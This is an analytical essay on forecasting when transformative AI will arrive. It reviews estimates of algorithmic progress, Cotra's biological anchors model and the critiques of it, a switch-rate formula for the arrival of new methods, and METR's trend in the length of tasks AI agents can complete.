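Later studies found faster progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the computing needed for a fixed result on ImageNet halves every nine months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). For language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed 231 systems and estimated that the computing needed halves every eight months (range 5 to 14 months), a 2.8× improvement a year.

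Epoch AI nevertheless attributed only 5 to 40 percent of the improvement to new algorithms and the rest to more computing and data. Methods can improve quickly and still account for a small share, because developers were increasing computing even faster. If they had increased it more slowly, the same inventions would have accounted for a larger share. The date formula requires the rate at which methods improve, which can't be calculated from the share alone.

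Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) report both kinds of figure in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study of 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to computing, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier. Improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. Yet the computing that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score on a broad test of knowledge fell 50-fold. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan said that better algorithms had dominated recent gains, but he was describing a later period, when frontier budgets may have grown differently.

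### Sixfold a year, give or take

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to overcome a practical problem, which is that AI systems soon master any single test. Their estimate took four steps:

1. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability.
2. They measured how much extra computing adds on that scale, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same methods and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of computing.
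3. They subtracted the gain that computing should have produced from the actual gain of leading models. That left 0.297 a year.
4. They converted the remainder back into computing. Since e raised to the power 0.297/0.168 is about 6, better methods and data were worth six times as much computing each year.

The second step is the weak one, because each family has only four models. The estimate is 4× a year with the slope from Llama 2 and 20× with the slope from Llama 3.1. A flatter slope raises the estimate in two ways, because it leaves more of the improvement unexplained and makes each unexplained point equivalent to more computing. Across the three families, estimates range from no improvement to 50×. Ho and colleagues also assumed that the saving is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

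Other researchers skip the statistics and find, for each date, the model that reaches a given score with the least training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that this compute falls 16× to 60× a year. Such figures describe how quickly developers can catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. They may include gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute, but that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

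Fitting a trend to a few models can also produce absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that trend continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 244 million.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in required computing per year | Range |
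|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models, first training stage, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models on many tests | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level, 2023–2025 | – | 16–60× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |

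The best guess in the last row comes from Anson Ho, lead author of Epoch AI's 2024 and 2025 studies, who calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make its estimate up to nine times too high. With newer data, the range of that estimate widened to 1.5×–64×.

Other kinds of evidence also support a rate of several times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× in 2025. The price of running a model that achieves a fixed score has fallen by about 3× a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The uncertainty in h matters, but less than its wide range might suggest. For a million-fold gap and computing that doubles every year, the forecast date is a little under 8 years away if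 h is 3 and about 4.6 years away if h is 10.

### A few large changes or many small ones

Epoch AI's rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that total by adding up individual changes. In small networks they could explain less than a hundredfold. At the computing budgets of 2023, their estimate rises to 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year:

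| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The second row refers to a correction that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Developers had been following a rule that put too much of each larger budget into bigger networks and too little into more text. The researchers found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They trained a model this way and named it Chinchilla.

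On these figures, two changes account for 88 percent of the gain, and both save more as the amount of computing grows. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that chips would provide over ten years if their performance doubled every two years. The figure of 352 depends on extrapolating the LSTM's curve from less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10²². When the researchers varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, though the exact factors would change.

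Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used a swap test to study progress after the Transformer arrived. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of computing, better text contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' table. Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with different texts. The two studies are therefore compatible with one very large change in design followed by many smaller improvements, mostly in data.

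Both studies found that gains overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han's separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but their combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9 from changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7. A forecaster who multiplies the savings announced in separate papers will overestimate the total.

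Patel and Han caution that carefully chosen text may matter less to large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also think many design improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in a comparison of small models.

If the largest gains depend on scale, h and g in the date formula are not independent. Gundlach and colleagues describe a case in which developers keep using one modern type of Transformer and only increase the computing. The efficiency of their models seems to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A measured h of 1.63 could therefore come entirely from larger computing budgets, in which case it would fall to 1 if those budgets stopped growing. *The Economics of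 Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing beyond what the available computing can exploit.

Actual progress has not depended on computing to that extent. Ho notes that models improved during the year before February 2026 without much growth in the computing used to train them, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Large changes of method have also continued. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models improved performance as much as the Transformer did on at least some tests. Reasoning models appeared seven years after the Transformer, and an average yearly rate spreads such jumps evenly over the years between them.

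## The biological anchors forecast and its record

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the largest cost-based forecast in AI. She estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Using an assumed yearly rate of algorithmic progress, she gave a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Effective compute has since grown much faster than she assumed, mainly because methods have improved faster.

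### Using the brain to estimate R

Chess programmers could measure how far their machines were from the world champion. Cotra had no such measure of progress toward human-level AI, so she used the human brain as evidence of how much computing might be enough. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a simpler version of this method to predict human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

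Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the main calculation. The brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells. If each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP, the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra raised this to 10¹⁶ for a machine, because engineered systems are often less efficient than natural ones. At about ten FLOP per parameter, a neural network running at that rate would have 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

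Measured curves for earlier networks then gave a training cost of roughly H × 10³⁰ FLOP. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change in the network has made it better or worse. A slot machine gives its verdict in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait years. Cotra didn't know which horizon transformative AI would need, so she used three ranges. She added three estimates based on biology, and called all six "anchors". Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

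| Anchor | What it assumes | Median R, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | About 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | About 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
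| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing done by nervous systems since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | R is higher than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

Alexander's summary has the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round, at 20 and 15 percent.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each. For the last figure, she treated the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because worms vastly outnumber larger animals. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor.

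### From FLOP to a date

These figures are for the methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra made three assumptions about growth:

- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, from a starting point of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and would level off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.
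- Better methods would halve the required computing every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

By 2040, for example, the first assumption multiplies computing per dollar by 256, and the second gives a budget of about $180 billion. That budget would buy roughly 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better methods also halve R every 2.5 years, they add another factor of 256, so the computing would be equivalent to about 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. A developer could therefore afford the short-horizon median and roughly the genome one, but would have only about a thirtieth of the computing needed for the medium-horizon one.

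Cotra combined all the anchors and got a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and a chance of about 78 percent by 2100. She released the work as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes her conservative median as 2090 and her aggressive median as 2040, which was still twenty years away.

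In 2022 Alexander tested the model by changing its inputs. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so the test couldn't show what would happen if several inputs were wrong in the same direction.

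### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). It is a dialogue with imaginary opponents about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds do.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that the amount of computing a brain does doesn't determine how much a machine needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computing just as differently, and that people find the comparison of FLOP more convincing only because they know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

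How much hardware AGI needs depends on how much its builders know. The date of AGI therefore depends on the hardware available, the state of knowledge, and how much hardware AGI needs at each state of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. Moravec had a good plot of the available hardware, but in 1988 he could not have known that AI would come to depend on a separate training stage that uses vastly more computing than running the finished program.

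Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress did not satisfy Yudkowsky, because he thought the next method would use computing in a different way, not just more efficiently. He tested her rate on past systems. If better methods halve the computing required every two to three years, then techniques from 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing, and a network design from before the Transformer should have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computing. He believed neither claim. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 77-fold gap between the LSTM and a modern Transformer supports him on language.

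If the current method will not produce AGI until 2050, researchers have three decades to look for one that needs less compute, and strong reasons to do so. Yudkowsky thought AGI by 2025 might come from a method that some researchers already knew, but that AGI in 2040 would come from one that Cotra didn't know about. In both cases, AGI would arrive before the forecast date.

Some of the replies Alexander collected accept that methods change but still defend the use of a computing trend. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more computing helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. Carl Shulman added that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computing to experiment with. If both are right, a computing trend can continue through several changes of method. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the relation between computing and performance would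 stay smooth across very different algorithms. Chess partly supports Xu, but the Go programs of 2006 could not have played as well as AlphaGo even on AlphaGo's hardware.

The history of forecasts also counts against the last step of Yudkowsky's argument. Moravec's date was too early, and the new method that arrived after 1988 needed far more computing than he had allowed for. A change of method can reveal requirements that nobody had included, so it doesn't always mean AI will arrive sooner. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's opponents ask how he can call the estimate uninformative and also say that it is too late. He concedes "some justice" in this, but replies that the estimate gave very little information about the date and that he had other reasons to think Cotra's dates were too late.

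### A bound or a best guess

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast as a way to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. He accepted that transformative AI almost certainly wouldn't come from one giant training run of the kind whose cost Cotra had estimated, that training data might be a worse obstacle than computing, and that a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, might make the giant run unnecessary.

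He still thought the calculation limited what a reasonable person could believe. He reasoned that by 2060 developers could probably afford even very wasteful training runs and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060, and about two in three by 2100. He had trouble understanding anyone who put the 2060 figure below 25 percent or above 75.

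This is close to reading the date as an upper bound, but Karnofsky's forecast is later than that reading implies. If cheaper methods can only bring the date forward, the chance of success by 2052, Cotra's median, should be above 50 percent. Karnofsky reached 50 percent only in 2060, because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof and lowered his probabilities accordingly.

Cotra didn't treat her date as a bound either. She expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the short term, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and to underestimate it in the long term, when somebody would probably have found another way to build it. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that the model's results were close to her overall view when she published them. Both she and Karnofsky knew the argument that a new method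 would make the date earlier, but neither ended up with a median earlier than the model's.

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky also disputes the claim that the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound. The computing a method needs can set an upper bound on the date only if the method works. He suspected that a network of GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size Cotra described, would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", at about the level he expected of a GPT-4. In that case no amount of computing would be enough for this method, so R would be infinite and the calculation would give no date.

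Karnofsky replied that he didn't expect the exact design of GPT-3 to be enough, but that something fairly similar was a strong contender, especially with decades in which to improve it. Events since then favour his view. Language models have gone far beyond GPT-4 and are still large networks that developers train by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. This shows that the broad family of methods on which Cotra based her forecast had not reached its limit when Yudkowsky wrote. It is not a clean test of his guess, however, because developers also added reinforcement learning and better data.

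### How fast effective compute grew

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. By then most forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. To find out what had gone wrong, Alexander used John Crox's 2025 comparison of Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements.

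Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing, even though billion-dollar training runs sounded strange in 2020. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, combining a 3.6-fold increase in physical computing with a 3.0-fold gain from better methods. According to Alexander, the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold growth from the two combined.

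He describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The date formula then gives 12 / log(3.6), or about 22 years, at the assumed rate and 12 / log(10.7), or about 12 years, at the measured one. Changing the two parts of the rate separately shows which of them mattered more:

| Growth in effective compute | Rate per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
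|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed, according to Alexander | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| With only physical computing corrected | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| As measured | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The first row probably makes the forecast look better than it was. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the same increase would take 30 years. She did expect spending to rise faster than that before 2025.

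Her low figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet. She lengthened this to two to three years because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like ImageNet, but not on a transformative task that nobody had yet achieved. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

The adjustment was a fairly small mistake. With the ImageNet rate unadjusted, the 22 years in the table would have been 18. Most of the error came from using an image test to predict progress in leading language models. Alexander explains the difference by saying that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target with few efficiency gains left to find, while many remained at the frontier.

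### One wrong rate, or the wrong kind of model

Alexander thinks this history mostly vindicates the framework. AI improved through larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra had expected, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. With one input corrected, he argues, the 2020 forecast would have looked remarkable six years later. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right about dates. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning reached it quickly or because something replaced deep learning. Alexander thinks the first is happening.

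His main evidence that the corrected model works is that Crox's version of it gives 2030, which matches current expectations. That is weaker evidence than matching an outcome, because nobody yet knows how much computing transformative AI takes. Faster growth also accounts for only part of the change in Crox's version. The new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also lowered R by nearly four orders of magnitude, based on an estimate that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research.

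Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the extreme ones cancel out and the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the average. A critic replied in 2026 with the example of an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10 percent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 percent chance of help from aliens. The two might cancel, but a prime minister would still wonder about the economist's other numbers. Averaging reduces random errors in estimates that are each roughly sound, and the critic doubted that a method that counts the computation done by nematodes produces sound estimates.

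A related criticism, which is harder to answer, concerns how Cotra estimated the efficiency of machine learning compared with the brain. Alexander relays it from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient, give or take one, after considering how dialysis machines compare with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a computer chip with the brain. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, so they would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

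Cotra treated R as the requirement for the methods of 2020 and reduced it each year from then on. If Schneider-Joseph is right, R was not specific to the methods of 2020, and a forecaster in 2000 could have used the same R as the starting point for the methods of that year. The choice between 2000 and 2020 as the base year changes later values of R by a factor of about 250 at Cotra's rate of progress, and by more than nine orders of magnitude at 3.0-fold a year. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes the forecast more sensitive to the base year, which Cotra had no good way to determine.

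The two sides are partly describing the same error. The model used a single term, the rate of algorithmic progress, to represent everything researchers would invent after 2020, so saying that this rate was wrong is close to saying that the forecast underestimated new methods. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could plot this part. He had also called the calculation nearly worthless, but its spending and price trends turned out to be informative. He was closer to right about the date, while Cotra better described how AI would improve over the next five years.

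Some readers saw the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested entirely on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, and criticised her for entering such rates as single numbers instead of ranges. A range from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold a year would by itself have spread the dates in the table from 2042 to 2033. Cotra's model instead gave dates as early as the median forecast of 2026 less than a 10 percent chance.

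### Whether reasoning models broke the trend

The argument over the framework depends partly on how to classify reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's capabilities index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The match is loose, since the first reasoning models came out in September, five months after the index began to rise faster.

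Alexander doesn't count this as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. It affected something Cotra's model did not measure, and he thinks it was probably too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. He is right about a one-off gain. A tenfold saving in training, the size of the estimate Gundlach and colleagues cite, brings the date forward by less than two years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about one year at 10.7-fold.

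The 2026 reply described reasoning models as exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4. Part of its improvement came from compute used while answering. The reply conceded that this didn't feel like as large a shift as the one from recurrent networks to Transformers. One response was that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person to do the task, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

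Even if reasoning models come close to a change of method, they don't explain why Cotra's date was so late, since most of the unexpected growth in effective compute came from ordinary improvements in training. They could affect future dates more. A lasting increase in the yearly growth rate would shorten every later forecast, whereas a single jump would shorten forecasts only once, and two years of data are not enough to tell which happened in 2024.

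## Adding the chance of a new method to a forecast

Cotra's model left new methods to a single rate of algorithmic progress. A forecaster can instead estimate the current method's date and the chance of a new method separately, then combine them in five steps:

1. State the cost-based date on condition that the current method stays in use.
2. Replace single growth rates with probability distributions.
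3. Add a switch rate, the chance per year that a new method arrives that can reach the goal.
4. Compare the result with trends in performance.
5. Test the procedure on past data.

### The current method's date

The first step is mostly to reword the forecast so that it depends on the current method. "AI will reach the goal in 2046" becomes "if developers keep using the current method, it has a 50 percent chance of reaching the goal by 2046". The forecaster has to define the method precisely enough that others can tell when it has changed. "Deep learning" is so broad that developers are unlikely to switch away from it, but it covers designs with very different costs. A narrower definition, such as "large Transformers trained on text and then with reinforcement learning", makes costs easier to project but a switch more likely.

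In an invented example for the second step, the gap between today's effective compute and the required amount is ten orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The date formula gives 20 years. But the forecaster isn't sure of either number, and thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the gap is between 7 and 13 orders of magnitude, and the same chance that growth is between 0.25 and 0.75 a year. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that the current method reaches the goal within t years is

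F(t) = Φ((0.5t − 10) / √(3² + (0.25t)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The top of the fraction is how far past the goal the forecaster expects the method to be, and the bottom is the uncertainty in that distance. After 20 years the chance is 50 percent. After 10 years the fraction is −5/3.9, or −1.28, and the chance is 10 percent. A forecast with single numbers would have given no chance at all of success within 10 years.

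Inputs whose errors tend to occur together, such as spending and chip supply, have to vary together in the calculation. Otherwise their errors partly cancel and the range of dates comes out too narrow. The method may also fail however much is spent on it, as Yudkowsky suspected of GPT-3's design. If the forecaster gives that a 20 percent chance, F falls by a fifth at every date, to 8 percent after 10 years and 40 percent after 20.

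### The switch-rate formula

The third step assumes that researchers invent new methods at random times, at an average rate of λ a year, and that each has a chance q of being good enough to reach the goal. Methods that are good enough then arrive at a rate of qλ, which is the switch rate. The chance that none arrives in s years is exp(−qλs), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. At a switch rate of 5 percent a year, the chance that none arrives in seven years is exp(−0.35), or about 70 percent.

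A new method also takes time to mature. If it needs L years between its invention and the goal, only methods invented in the first t − L years can succeed by year t, and the chance that none does is exp(−qλ(t − L)). The chance that the current method hasn't succeeded by then is 1 − F(t). If the two routes are independent, multiplying these gives the chance that nobody has reached the goal, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that somebody has:

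P(T ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − F(t)) × exp(−qλ(t − L))

T is the time when somebody reaches the goal. The formula applies when t is greater than L. Before L, only the current method can succeed, so the chance is F(t).

In the example, F(10) is 10 percent. With a switch rate of 5 percent a year and a delay of three years, the chance of success within 10 years is 1 − 0.90 × 0.70, or about 37 percent, most of which comes from methods that don't exist yet.

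The forecast depends a good deal on the length of the delay. AlphaFold 2 came two years after the first AlphaFold, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol ten years after Coulom introduced his tree search. With a delay of seven years, the 37 percent in the example falls to 23 percent.

The formula also counts only methods invented after the date of the forecast. When Hsu estimated in 2007 how much computing power brute-force Go would need, Monte Carlo tree search was already a year old. If similar inventions from the past few years are already maturing, the number of methods that mature in the next ten years will equal the number researchers invent in ten years. The delay between invention and maturity then drops out of the formula, and the answer rises to 45 percent.

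### Estimating the rate from a handful of events

The five historical cases give a rough estimate of the switch rate. The waits between forecast and goal were about 7, 9, 13, 19 and 50 years, or 98 in total. Subtracting three years from each wait for a method to mature leaves 83 years in which a new method could have arrived in time. Four new methods arrived in those years, a rate of about 4.8 percent a year.

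With only four events, that rate is very uncertain. For random events, a count of four is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2, by the usual 95 percent standard. Dividing by 83 years gives a range of 1.3 to 12.3 percent a year. This table applies both ends of the range, along with the 5 percent rate, to the invented forecast:

| Years from now | Current method only | Switch rate 1.3% | Switch rate 5% | Switch rate 12.3% |
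|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 37% | 62% |
| 15 | 30% | 40% | 62% | 84% |
| 20 | 50% | 60% | 79% | 94% |
| 30 | 73% | 81% | 93% | 99% |

With a 5 percent chance of a new method each year, the median date moves from 20 years away to about 12.5. But the chance of success within 10 years could be from 18 to 62 percent, and that range accounts only for the uncertainty from having so few events.

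The choice of cases adds more uncertainty. Translation accounts for 47 of the 83 years, and leaving it out raises the rate to 8.3 percent. The strictest way of counting, which keeps only translation as a new method, lowers the rate to 1.2 percent. Including goals that nobody has reached would also lower it. Two such goals, each 40 years old, would add 74 years without a success and reduce the rate to 2.5 percent and the ten-year figure to 25 percent.

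A forecaster can learn little about how often methods change from a period without a change. At a switch rate of 30 percent a year, there is still a 5 percent chance that ten years will pass without a new method, so a decade without one can't rule out a rate nearly that high.

A forecaster who wants a single answer from a range of rates should average the probabilities those rates produce, not the rates themselves. Someone who thinks rates of 1.3 and 12.3 percent are equally likely should average the resulting probabilities, 18 and 62 percent, and report 40 percent. Putting the average rate into the formula gives 44 percent, and the gap grows over longer periods.

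### What the formula leaves out

A forecaster can easily count the same inventions twice, because measured rates of algorithmic progress often include past changes of method, so F may already include future ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods for language models improved by about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, but by only about 1.2× without the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. For a million-fold gap and computing that doubles every year, the faster rate gives a date just under 10 years away and the slower rate about 16 years. Combining the faster rate with a full switch rate makes the date too early. A forecaster can instead combine the slower rate with a switch rate, or use the faster rate and limit the switch rate to changes bigger than any in the record.

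The two routes may not be independent. A funding slump would slow both. Bigger computers help the current method and also let researchers try ideas that used to need too much computing. When the two routes tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the formula gives. It can be higher if researchers look harder for alternatives once the current method stalls. In the example, the current method has a 10 percent chance of success within ten years and a new method has about a 30 percent chance, so the combined chance must be between about 30 and 40 percent however the two are related. Dependence therefore matters much less here than the uncertainty in the switch rate.

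A more serious limit is that the correction can only bring dates forward. Since exp(−qλ(t − L)) is never more than 1, the result is never lower than F. Turing, Moravec and IBM all gave dates that were too early, mainly because R was too low for the goal people had in mind. Adding a switch rate to an F that is already too optimistic makes the forecast worse. The forecaster has to allow for this error in F itself, with a wide range for R and some chance that the method never works.

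### Envelope curves

The fourth step uses a different kind of evidence, the envelope curve. A single technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve. By the time it levels off, a newer technology may already be overtaking it. An envelope curve is one line drawn along the tops of successive S-curves, and the physicist Robert Ayres promoted its use in the 1960s. Forecasters extend this line without having to name the next technology.

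Particle accelerators are the standard example. Each design reached a limit on the energy it could give to a particle, but physicists kept inventing new designs, and the record energy rose roughly tenfold every six to eight years for several decades. A forecast of the record energy based on any one design would have levelled off too soon.

An envelope curve already includes past changes of method at their average pace, so it needs no separate switch rate. Extending the curve means assuming that new methods will keep arriving about as often as before, which they may not. Airliner speeds, for example, rose with each new generation of engines until the jets of about 1960. They have hardly changed since, apart from Concorde, because flying faster than sound costs too much.

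### METR's task-length trend

The best-known curve of this kind in AI is METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate by task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

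*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on release in 2023, OpenAI's o3 about two hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and 20 minutes, with a likely range of about 3 to 12 hours.

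The rate of growth depends on where the line begins. The last column below extends each rate from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to the end of 2026:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 22 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 44 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17× | About 120 hours |

The trend covers the introduction of reasoning models, the nearest thing to a change of method since the Transformer. They showed up as a steeper slope, not a sudden jump. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. It had seemed that a large increase in reinforcement learning could take models to eight-hour tasks by then, but no very large jump had occurred.

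Some of the steepening may come from the tasks themselves. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days with mostly the same models. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

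Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes growth since 2024 look faster than it was. But the pace stayed high afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed one-hour tasks in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 managed tasks of more than five hours nine months later, which is a doubling about every 113 days.

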